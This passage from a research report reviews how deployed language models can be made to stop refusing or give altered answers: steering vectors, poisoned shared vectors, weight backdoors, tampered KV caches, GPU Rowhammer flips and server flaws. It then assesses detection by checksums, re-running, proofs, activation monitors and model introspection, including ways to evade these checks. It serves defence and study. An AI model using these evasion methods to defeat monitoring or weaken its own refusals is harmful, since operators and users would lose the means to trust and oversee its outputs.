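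Xiong and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the states of harmful requests in two dimensions. About 60% of the steered states fell on the harmless requests' side of the plot. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, so the percentage depends partly on how it arranged the points.

Li and colleagues found that steering could make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. They used nine vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With plain requests, the compliance rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreak templates (fixed wordings meant to get around refusals), the rate rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50.

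One illustration in the paper shows Qwen2.5-14B rising from 4% to 42% under steering alone. This is hard to reconcile with the average change of 3.3 points that the paper reports for the same model with plain requests.

They also say that steering left the models' general abilities virtually unchanged, but their MMLU scores don't clearly support this. Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points, while Qwen2.5-7B gained up to 12.3. Gemma-7B scored 22% with or without steering. Guessing on four-choice questions would give about 25%, so the test could hardly have detected any loss in that model.

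### Can a narrow edit cause broad misbehaviour?

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether editing the activations could have a similar effect without changing the weights. They built steering vectors from the differences between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original.

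All six models complied with harmful requests more often than before, and more often than the fine-tuned versions did. The rate rose most in Qwen2.5-32B, from 1.6% to 57.5% on StrongREJECT and from 4.3% to 62% on HEx-PHI. It rose least in Gemma3-12B, from 2.9% to 11.2% and from 2.7% to 15.3%, respectively. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, which suggests that the insecure examples were responsible.

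Strong edits ruined the model's answers. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose to 37.4% and then fell to zero as the edits got stronger. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the model had stopped functioning rather than become safe.

The tests don't quite match the claim of emergent misalignment, though. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether a model stops refusing. Cao and colleagues note that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests while giving bad answers to open-ended questions. Their results are good evidence that a vector from one narrow task can weaken refusals across many subjects, but weaker evidence of emergent misalignment in the original sense. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) came closer to testing that, finding that vectors for writing vulnerable code also led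 to harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions.

### Why do edits weaken refusals?

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its residual stream. Removing this direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Li and colleagues argue that other steering vectors affect refusals because they overlap with the refusal direction. In the formula for side effects, w would be the refusal direction, and a vector with a negative cosine similarity to it would make the model less likely to refuse. The researchers compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on compliance with harmful requests. With one of the jailbreak templates, the overlap explained at least 85% of the differences in the vectors' effects in five of the six models. In the smallest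 model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%, although the relationship was strong in that model's other two tests.

This correlation rests on only nine vectors per model and doesn't establish the cause. Li and colleagues therefore used projection to remove the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it. This removed only about 15% to 25% of the effect in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest, which suggests that the overlap isn't the whole explanation.

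They suggest this may be because refusal depends on several directions, as other researchers have argued, or because later layers recreate what the projection removed. Either explanation would make the overlap with one direction a poor test of whether a vector is safe.

Korznikov and colleagues reject simple overlap with a known refusal direction as an explanation for their results, because the features that weakened refusals had cosine similarities close to zero with that direction. Random vectors should also overlap with it very little, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in magnitude. Half of the random vectors would point slightly towards refusal.

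Korznikov and colleagues also found that a feature that worked on one harmful request often failed on others. The requests that the model refuses least firmly tended only slightly to get through first, whereas they should nearly always do so if every vector worked by weakening the same refusal direction. The researchers think that edits instead disrupt how the model arrives at a refusal, in ways that depend on the request.

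The two findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues predict a vector's average effect over 100 requests, and an average can be predictable even when nobody can tell which requests will get through. The two groups also used different kinds of vectors. Overlap with the refusal direction probably explains much of the difference in effect between trait vectors, but not why vectors almost at right angles to that direction weaken refusals at all. Testing both kinds of vector on the same model, with the same requests and judge, would help settle this.

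Anyone checking a vector before using it can calculate its overlap with the refusal direction in almost no time, while testing it on a large set of harmful requests is much slower. But a low overlap doesn't show that a vector is safe, because most of the effect survived in Li and colleagues' projection test. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that even testing could cover every feature and request. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and again whenever the vector or its settings change. This seems sensible, particularly for vectors from outside sources, since *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how a contributor could poison the shared data behind them.

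### Steering that makes models safer

The same arithmetic can strengthen refusals. When Li and colleagues reversed the sign of their vectors, the effects roughly reversed, so a vector that had made a model more compliant now made it less compliant.

But more refusals don't necessarily mean better behaviour. Among the vectors that reduced harmful compliance, one pushed models towards opposing LGBTQ rights and another towards coordinating with other AI systems, traits few developers would want. The first vector also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

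Xiong and colleagues tried to avoid the side effects by including harmful requests in the examples they used to build a vector meant to reduce needless refusals. In a preliminary test, the new vector weakened safety less than the original did and was still useful.

Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues presented a general method for finding concept vectors in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in 2026. They steered models with these vectors both to expose weaknesses in the models' safeguards and to reduce misaligned behaviour.

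Protective steering can help against people who only send prompts, but it offers little protection against someone who can edit the activations, because they can subtract the protective vector or add a different one.

### What this means for frontier systems

The four studies in the table used open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights, some of them from 2023 and 2024, so they provide no harmful-compliance rates for the most capable closed systems. However, Anthropic's evaluation-awareness tests on Claude Opus 4.6 showed that steering works on at least one large commercial model.

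Larger models don't seem to be reliably more resistant to steering. The average effect of steering grew with each increase in the size of Qwen2.5 under one of Li and colleagues' jailbreak templates, but under the other it was largest at 14B and smaller at 32B. In Cao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5 on HEx-PHI, the 9B model complied most often, at 39.7%, followed by the 27B model at 35.3% and the 4B model at 27%. Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but they tested concepts in general, not only refusals.

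Commercial systems also have safeguards outside the model, which may include separate classifiers that check prompts and answers. Editing the main model's activations wouldn't switch these classifiers off. The main tests in the four studies measured the models on their own, so they may overstate how many harmful answers would reach a user. An attacker who controls the machine might also be able to bypass the classifiers.

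A harmful answer from a 7B model may contain little that an attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere. A much more capable model could give more accurate and detailed help, so even a low rate of compliance with harmful requests could be serious in a frontier system.

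## How could an edit enter a deployed system unnoticed?

An operator could unknowingly introduce a harmful edit by using a poisoned steering vector, or an intruder could make one by altering the software, the stored cache or the contents of the memory chips. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all four attacks, mostly on small open-weight models, but they usually gave themselves the access that a real intruder would first have to gain.

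| Route | What the intruder must already control | Whose answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared steering vector or dataset | A file that the operator chooses to download and apply | Everyone whose requests the operator steers with it |
| Modified model file or serving program | The weights before deployment, or the code that runs the model | Everyone who uses that copy |
| Tampered cache | Stored keys and values, or, in some designs, just a chat account | Anyone whose request reads the altered entries |
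| Hardware fault | A program running on the same graphics processor | Anyone whose request uses the altered memory |

### Poisoned steering vectors

People already share steering vectors. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, can apply a downloaded vector with a single option, and Hugging Face hosts vectors for several well-known models. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026) tested whether an attacker could hide a jailbreak in a vector with a harmless label.

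Each dataset had 20 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair were identical except that one included an instruction, such as to answer in Spanish or in lowercase letters. As usual, the vector was the difference between the two sets' average states. The attacker's software replaced up to five tokens per prompt with similar ones, such as "concise" for "short" or "poetry" for "poem", but didn't change the instruction. It chose replacements that turned the vector towards a direction that weakens refusals, and changed 4% to 6% of the tokens.

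Each replacement has a small effect, but the effects add up. Suppose a state has two numbers, one for Spanish and one for weaker refusals. With the original prompts, the two averages are (2, 0.1) and (0, 0), so the vector, which is their difference, is (2, 0.1). If the replacements change the averages to (2, 0.6) and (0, −0.5), the vector becomes (2, 1.1). It still makes the model answer in Spanish, but now also makes refusals less likely.

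A cautious user might recompute the vector from the published prompts and get (2, 1.1) again. The match proves that the vector came from those prompts, but the attacker changed the prompts themselves. A cryptographic certificate that the calculation was correct wouldn't reveal that change either. To detect it, the user would need the original prompts, which the attacker has no reason to publish.

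The researchers made vectors for four traits in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with clean vectors at the same strength. The poisoned vectors also produced their advertised traits about as well as the clean ones, so a user who tried them only on harmless prompts would usually notice nothing wrong. The lowercase vector for Gemma was an exception, because even the clean version worked only 14% of the time.

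Reading the prompts didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned prompts as harmful or tampered with. Eleven of the 17 were versions of one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a 10-year-old, in which the software had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender".

Removing the refusal direction from the vector by projection worked much better, eliminating 82% of the added compliance on average while barely affecting the advertised trait. Li and colleagues did the same to their trait vectors, which were not designed around the refusal direction, and most of the effect on refusals remained. The defence may therefore work mainly against attackers who rely on that direction. The researchers who found the 82% reduction also tested an attacker who keeps the vector's overlap with the refusal direction low, and that attack mostly failed. They didn't test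 one who searches for any vector that produces harmful answers, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that such vectors exist.

The attack works only against open-weight models, because the attacker needs the target model's weights to choose the replacements. The researchers tested no model with more than 8 billion weights. But the attacker can publish the vector and wait for someone to use it, without breaking into anything.

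### Modified model files and serving programs

Someone who can change the model file before deployment can build an effect similar to that of an activation edit into the weights, as Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. The serving program can also change any activation as it runs the model, so whoever controls that program can make an edit without altering the model file. Checking that the weights are unchanged would not reveal this second kind of edit.

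An intruder might gain that control with a stolen password or through a software flaw. In April 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32444, that affected servers using Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. The software accepted data over unprotected network connections and unpacked it with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, so anyone who could reach those connections could run their own code on the server. The developers gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and fixed it in version 0.8.5. The next month they disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-47277, in another feature for transferring caches. Both features were optional, and servers that didn't use them weren't vulnerable to these flaws.

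In August 2025, the security firm Wiz described three flaws in Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's program for serving models, that an attacker could combine to take over the server without logging in. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and the attacker could use that name to read and write data there. Wiz warned that an attacker could steal models or manipulate their responses. Nvidia released a fix.

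The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported more Triton flaws in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) in August and *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) in September. It listed the affected versions and urged administrators to install updates. It didn't explain what an intruder could do with the flaws, so the notices aren't evidence that anyone could have reached activations.

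The vLLM and Wiz disclosures are better evidence. They concern control of the server in general, but someone who can run code inside the serving program can normally reach the activations too. The two vLLM flaws also show that moving caches between machines can give outsiders a way into the server.

### Swapping part of a cache

An intruder who can write to the cache doesn't need to control the program. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with an attack they call history swapping, which replaces part of the cache with keys and values from another text while the model is answering. The intruder also has to run the same model to prepare the replacement.

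The researchers asked four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, to explain how to extract espresso. Partway through each answer, they overwrote the most recent part of the cache with entries from a text about the life cycle of a star. They varied the timing, the size of the replaced part, the layers and the length of the answer across 324 runs.

The topic changed in 64 runs, all of which overwrote every layer. Overwriting only a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The settings listed in the paper imply that 108 runs overwrote every layer, so the attack worked in about 59% of those. The results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that edits to later layers can consistently redirect the text, though in one model, editing the last quarter of the layers made a numbered list repeat items 6 to 8.

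A larger edit didn't always have a larger effect. In one series with Qwen3-8B, replacing a quarter of the cache had no obvious effect for about 800 tokens, and then the answer turned to stars. Replacing half made the model repeat "1000" until it reached the length limit. Replacing three quarters changed the topic immediately, yet the answer still ended with a table about coffee, probably because the rest of the cache still held the original request. Each setting had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

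The experiment tested only one pair of topics, and the success rate could be quite different for other pairs. A coffee guide that turns into an astronomy lesson is also easy to notice. An attacker would probably gain more from a small change, such as a different dose in medical advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether history swapping can produce one.

### Poisoning a cache through ordinary chat

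Some experimental systems keep the KV caches of a model's earlier reasoning and reuse them when anyone asks a related question. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) showed that a user could poison these shared caches just by chatting with the model.

A passage's cached keys and values depend on the text before it. If the system discards the earlier text but keeps the later passage's cache, that cache still carries some of the earlier text's influence. A filter that checks only the words of the retained passage can miss that influence. The filter the researchers tried flagged 1% of the passages.

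The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on science questions and programming tasks. An attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer or wrote code with a particular fault. Attacks succeeded up to 79% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's exact question, and 16% to 46% of the time when the attacker had prepared for related questions. When the researchers computed the cache of each retained passage without the discarded text, it misled the models less often, which supports their explanation.

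The success rates may be lower in practice. The researchers built the store from poisoned examples, but a real one would also contain unpoisoned entries, which the system might retrieve instead. On the multiple-choice science questions, the models sometimes picked the attacker's answer even without poisoning.

Ordinary prefix caching, as in vLLM, avoids this problem because it reuses a block only if all the text up to that point is the same. vLLM checks for a match by comparing each block's hash, a short code computed from the text. In February 2025, however, its developers disclosed that attackers could predict these hashes on servers running Python 3.12, and so write a different prompt with the same hash (CVE-2025-25183). Another user's request could then use the wrong cache. The developers rated the flaw low severity and fixed it in version 0.7.2.

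### Changing memory with Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose or gain charge, which can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The program can then change data it has no permission to write. To attack a language model this way, an attacker needs to run a program on the same graphics processor as the model, for example as another customer of a cloud service.

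*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first such attack on Nvidia graphics processors. The attack cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% on an A6000, a workstation card, according to The Hacker News (2025). An operator would quickly notice damage on that scale.

Some of the same researchers later developed an attack that gives the intruder much more control. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt the page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and write any part of the graphics processor's memory and go on to take over the host computer, as BleepingComputer explains in *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The researchers also used the attack to steal cryptographic keys (The Hacker News, 2026). GPUBreach threatens activations more than isolated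 bit flips do, because the attacker could copy or overwrite as much of the KV cache as they liked. Two other 2026 attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, can also lead to control of the host machine. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes GeForge doing this on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

The main protection is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. ECC stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but in August OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, warned its members about GPUThor, an attack that flips several bits at once to overwhelm ECC. ECC still makes the attack much harder to hide. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites results from an A6000 with ECC on, which had 94 detectable errors for each silent change. But ECC uses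 some memory and slows the processor, so some cloud providers leave it off by default.

According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on graphics processors with high-bandwidth memory. The processors that run the largest commercial models mostly use this memory, so the demonstrated danger is mainly to smaller models on cheaper cards.

### One flipped bit in a shared cache

When many requests begin with the same system prompt, vLLM keeps one cached copy of that prompt for all of them, so an error in that copy can affect many users. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated such errors by flipping one bit in Qwen3-8B's cached values in software.

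Each cached number has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the remaining digits. The effect depends on which bit flips. The number 1 becomes 1.5 if the highest digit bit flips, −1 if the sign bit flips, and infinity if the highest exponent bit flips.

In 2,400 trials, bit flips at 13 of the 16 positions gave coherent but altered output, and fewer than 1% of trials at any of these positions gave gibberish. Nearly all the gibberish came from flips in the three highest exponent bits. A flip at one of the 13 positions changed 20% to 50% of the answers on average. Many changes were trivial, such as giving oxygen instead of helium as an example of an atom's name. Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected, which would make the error hard to find in overall statistics. The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests.

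A changed answer can still be correct, so Yamamoto and Matsuura's later study, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured the harm. The table gives the results for flips of the highest digit bit at 30 random places in the cache, counting only questions that the model answered correctly before the flip.

| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that were wrong | All answers that became wrong |
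|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| General-knowledge questions | 0.5% | 59% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 6% | 3.8% |

The 59% is probably too high, because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers with different spelling or wording. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they got 47%. For comparison with the 3.8%, changing only how the requests were batched made 1.5% of the reasoning answers wrong. Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. The resulting errors look like ordinary mistakes, so the researchers recommend checking the cached blocks instead of the answers.

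They also tested a system prompt that told a software company's support assistant to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model at least once gave the required refusal but then added a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position. They tested each flip on 89 requests, and only 12 of the 2,670 answers contained such a claim, all in response to the same two requests.

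These experiments assume that the attacker can flip a chosen bit position in the shared cache. The flip's location in the cache was random, and the attacker couldn't control which answers went wrong or what they contained. A real attacker would have to find out that the system prompt is in the cache, cause a usable flip, and make it land in the shared block. Other researchers have shown how to detect a cached prompt and flip some of the relevant bits. CacheTrap, an attack by Al Nahian and colleagues, flipped a bit in a KV cache on a real A6000 GPU, but only in the short-lived cache of a single request. Nobody has yet shown a physical flip in a long-lived shared block.

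Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and offered a patch. The maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Their reasoning seems sound for a service that uses dedicated GPUs or high-bandwidth memory, but less convincing for one that shares an A6000 with other customers and has ECC turned off.

### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

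None of the studies described here reports an intruder editing activations in someone else's deployed model. The closest example is probably from Korznikov and colleagues, who got harmful answers by steering a model through Goodfire's public interface, but Goodfire permitted those edits.

Intruders have gained the kind of access needed to edit a deployed model's activations. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into servers running Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray let anyone who could connect to an exposed server run code on it. Oligo reported that attackers stole passwords and keys and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Someone with that much control could also have read or edited activations, but they may have had little reason to, since mining and stolen credentials were easier ways to make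 money.

These studies report no actual case, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the researchers were testing what an attacker could do, not investigating break-ins. Most activations would also be gone by the time anyone investigated. The logs might contain an odd answer, but no trace of the edit that caused it.

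## How can an edited computation be detected?

The most reliable checks compare a model's cache or activations with a record that an intruder can't alter, or with a second run on a trusted machine. Readings from activation monitors and the model's own reports are weaker evidence, because someone who can edit the activations may be able to change both.

Reading the answers is a poor check because an edited model can still write fluently. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's bit-flip experiments, every wrong answer to a programming or general-knowledge question kept the required format, though 303 of 659 wrong answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions did not. Comparing an answer with an earlier one to the same prompt doesn't help much either. Changing only how the server grouped requests into batches altered 11% of the programming answers, almost as many as the 13% that a flipped bit altered.

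Even visible faults can go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks.

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for stored data | A cache block with its earlier contents | Edits made before the software computes the code | Reading each block again before use |
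| Re-running | Activations or tokens with those from a trusted run | Responses nobody re-runs, and edits smaller than rounding noise | One extra pass per checked response |
| Cryptographic proof | Each proved step with the rules of the model | Steps outside the sample | Minutes of computing, even for small models |
| Activation monitor | Activations with known patterns | Edits that match no pattern | Under 1% more time in one test |
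| Model's own report | Nothing external | Most edits, without special training or prompting | An extra question to the model |

### Checksums and secret keys

A checksum is a short code computed from data, and it nearly always changes if the data change. Yamamoto and Matsuura added one to each of vLLM's shared cache blocks. When a block is full, their software copies its keys and values to ordinary memory, computes a code with SHA-256, and stores the code with the block's other records. Before a request reuses the block, the software computes the code again. If the two codes differ, it discards the block and the model recomputes it from the text.

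The check caught all 120 flipped bits and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. But this test handled one request at a time, on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On most servers, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block between the two processors. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens fills 62 blocks, so the server would have to copy about 140 megabytes for every request that reuses the prompt.

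An intruder can still change a block after the check but before the graphics processor reads it. The check also can't detect a block that was bad from the start. If a user poisons a cache through ordinary chat, the code still matches because nobody has altered the block since the model computed it.

Anyone can compute SHA-256, so an intruder who can overwrite both a block and its stored hash can make them match. Suppose, as a simpler example, that a block holds 3, 1 and 4, and the stored code is the last digit of their sum, 8. If a fault turns the 4 into a 5, the sum becomes 9, which doesn't match the stored 8, so the software detects the error. An intruder who makes the same change can also replace the stored 8 with a 9, and the check will pass.

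A message authentication code prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. Say the key is (2, 7, 5), the data is (3, 1, 4), and the code is the last digit of 2 × 3 + 7 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 33, which is 3. Changing the 4 to a 5 makes the correct code 8, but an intruder without the key has only a one in ten chance of guessing it. Real codes, such as HMAC-SHA-256, are too long to guess in practice.

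Yamamoto and Matsuura's design keeps the codes in the host computer's memory and the blocks in the graphics processor's. An intruder who can only flip bits on the graphics processor can't replace the codes, so even the version without a key should detect the flips. An attack that can take over the host, such as GPUBreach, would defeat it. Yamamoto and Matsuura also say a faster, non-cryptographic checksum could replace SHA-256. That seems fine for random flips but risky against someone who can choose the altered values, because they could look for values that give the same code.

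A keyed code has to cover the block's text and position as well as its numbers. Otherwise an intruder could copy in a block from another conversation together with its valid code. The code also fails if the intruder can get the key, as they can if they control the serving program.

### Re-running the model

A code for stored data can't show that the model computed the data correctly. A verifier can check this by running the same model on the same text and comparing the activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that this check often takes a third to a fifth of the time needed to generate the answer, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel.

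Sending full activations would mean thousands of numbers per token, so the provider sends a short fingerprint instead. *TOPLOC* (2025) makes one from the largest activations, and it detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single fixed threshold fails to detect smaller changes, such as rounding the weights. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies each activation vector a by a random matrix P that the provider and verifier both generate from a shared seed:

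f = Pa

If P has eight rows, it reduces 4,096 numbers to eight. The verifier computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This kind of random projection roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. Two tokens were enough to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. On matching hardware, fingerprints that could detect a cache rounded to 8 bits used less than half a byte per token.

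These experiments used misconfigured servers, not steering vectors or swapped caches. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another verification proposal, does include tampered activations in its list of attacks. In principle, a fingerprint from the last layer should reveal many edits to earlier layers, because later layers compute from the altered state.

But an intruder can get around fingerprints by steering the model into writing a harmful answer, running the unedited model over that answer, and sending the fingerprint from the second run. That fingerprint would match because it shows only what the model computes when it reads the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore calls these methods proofs of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

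Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, makes this trick much harder by checking which tokens the model picked. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but if the provider and verifier use the same random seed, over 98% of their tokens match, so a token that the unedited model would have been very unlikely to pick stands out. The method adds no overhead for the provider. However, it needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 1,000 to 5,000 for subtler changes, so a small edit to one short answer could easily go undetected.

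Both methods require the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them. For these customers, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a check in which the provider records activations at the boundaries between groups of layers, and the customer recomputes selected groups inside a trusted execution environment.

### How many responses to check

Suppose an intruder alters 1% of 1,000 responses, and the operator re-runs 5% of them at random. Each of the ten altered responses has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

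1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

These figures assume that a re-run always detects an altered response. To raise the chance of catching at least one to 95%, the operator would have to re-run about 26% of the responses. If the intruder continues at the same rate for 10,000 responses, re-running 5% of them has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one alteration. But an intruder who alters a single answer for a single victim escapes 95% of the time when only 5% of responses are re-run.

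If each check wrongly flags 1% of unaltered responses, 50 checks have about a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm, almost the same as the chance of catching the intruder. An operator would therefore need a much stricter threshold or a second check before acting on an alarm.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. *NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for proving each layer's computation separately, considers a provider who knows which layers the auditor will check and tampers only with the others. Similarly, a provider could run the model unedited only on requests that look like tests.

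### Why honest runs disagree

Two unedited runs of the same computation can give different numbers because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times. It gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token.

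On fixed hardware, special software can make repeated runs identical, so a verifier can treat any difference as suspicious. Most large services use several kinds of hardware, so a verifier has to measure how much honest runs differ and flag only larger differences, which means smaller edits can go undetected. With one Qwen model, switching to different serving software changed the results about as much as rounding the cache to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main comparison, but an operator who has to accept both programs would also have to accept edits of that size. How strongly someone could steer a model within these limits is unknown.

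### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a customer that a computation followed the rules, while keeping the weights secret. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then produces a proof for each response, which the customer can check without running the model.

These proofs are slow to produce, though they are getting faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient full system now takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to process the same prompt.

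Proving only a random sample of the steps takes less computation than proving all of them. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the activations at every chunk boundary before learning which chunks it must prove. In their test, the provider proved the first and last chunks and three random ones in 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the proofs in 46 seconds. The prototype doesn't hide the weights, so it isn't yet a zero-knowledge system.

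This kind of sampling is poorly suited to finding an activation edit. If an intruder adds a steering vector between two layers, the later layers still process the altered state correctly, so only one step is computed incorrectly. Checking three random chunks out of 161 gives a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including the one with that step. A 50% chance would require checking 81 chunks. Last-layer fingerprints have an advantage because they are used to compare the altered run with a clean one, so the effects of the edit can add up.

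Lim and Yong also generate their proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. On the smaller TinyLlama, this version agreed with the ordinary one on the most likely next token about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the server's original run was unedited.

Song's system works with the server's ordinary arithmetic, which removes that problem. But at its default settings, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation (weighted by compute) or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Song designed it to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider who has run the full computation. Adding a steering vector takes very little computation and would usually fall below the threshold. Song's paper is a recent preprint by an independent researcher, so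 its claims need outside testing.

### Monitoring activations

An operator can also monitor activations without recomputing anything. The simplest monitor looks for unusual values, such as vectors much longer than normal. In the earlier toy example, the edit for formal tone increased the state's length from 2.3 to 3.6. But unusual prompts can also produce unusual activations, and an intruder could scale the edited vector back to its original length. Keys and values copied from another real conversation may look normal.

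*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for known kinds of behaviour. It uses a small network trained to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat or discussing payment. Operators combine these elements into rules. The phishing rule, for example, applies if the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click a link, asking them to provide something, or dealing with personal information. When a rule applies, the system can stop the answer, and the operator can see which elements triggered the rule.

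On invented conversations covering nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL was right 96% of the time on average, counting harmful and harmless conversations equally. It falsely flagged at most 2% of closely related harmless conversations in any category, but 8.8% of a general collection of chatbot conversations. It added 0.21 milliseconds per token, less than 1% of the running time.

GAVEL was also better than GPT-4, which reads the text, at detecting harmful conversations that the researchers had padded with harmless chat. GPT-4 detected only 12% of those about delusional thinking, while GAVEL detected over 85% in every category.

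GAVEL's tests covered misuse by users, not activation edits. It would detect an edit only if the result matched one of its rules. A steering vector that made the model write phishing emails might trigger one, but a vector that changed a dose in medical advice probably wouldn't. Rozenfeld and colleagues also left for future work any attacks designed to avoid GAVEL's cognitive elements. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) described GAVEL as still a research project.

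An operator generally can't trust such a monitor if the intruder controls the same machine. Someone who controls the serving program can give the monitor clean activations, change its score or switch it off. They can also edit a layer after the ones the monitor reads. Moving the monitor to another machine doesn't solve this if the intruder still controls which activations are sent to it. Remote attestation may help by showing which software is running.

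A monitor is more useful against an intruder with narrower access, such as someone who can alter a cache store but can't reach the serving program. The operator still has to weigh that benefit against the loss of privacy from reading every user's activations.

### Asking the model

Some models can report that someone has edited their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed anything. Anthropic first announced this work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

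Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when the researchers chose a suitable layer and strength. Uzay Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), put the false-alarm rate in that study at around 0%. When the model succeeded, it reported the injection before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

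How models detect edits to their own activations is still unclear. Macar and colleagues cite a replication in open-weight models that found a model may notice an edit but make up the concept involved. A simpler possible explanation, also discussed in the replication, is that the edit makes the preceding text seem improbable to the model, which then reports this as an anomaly.

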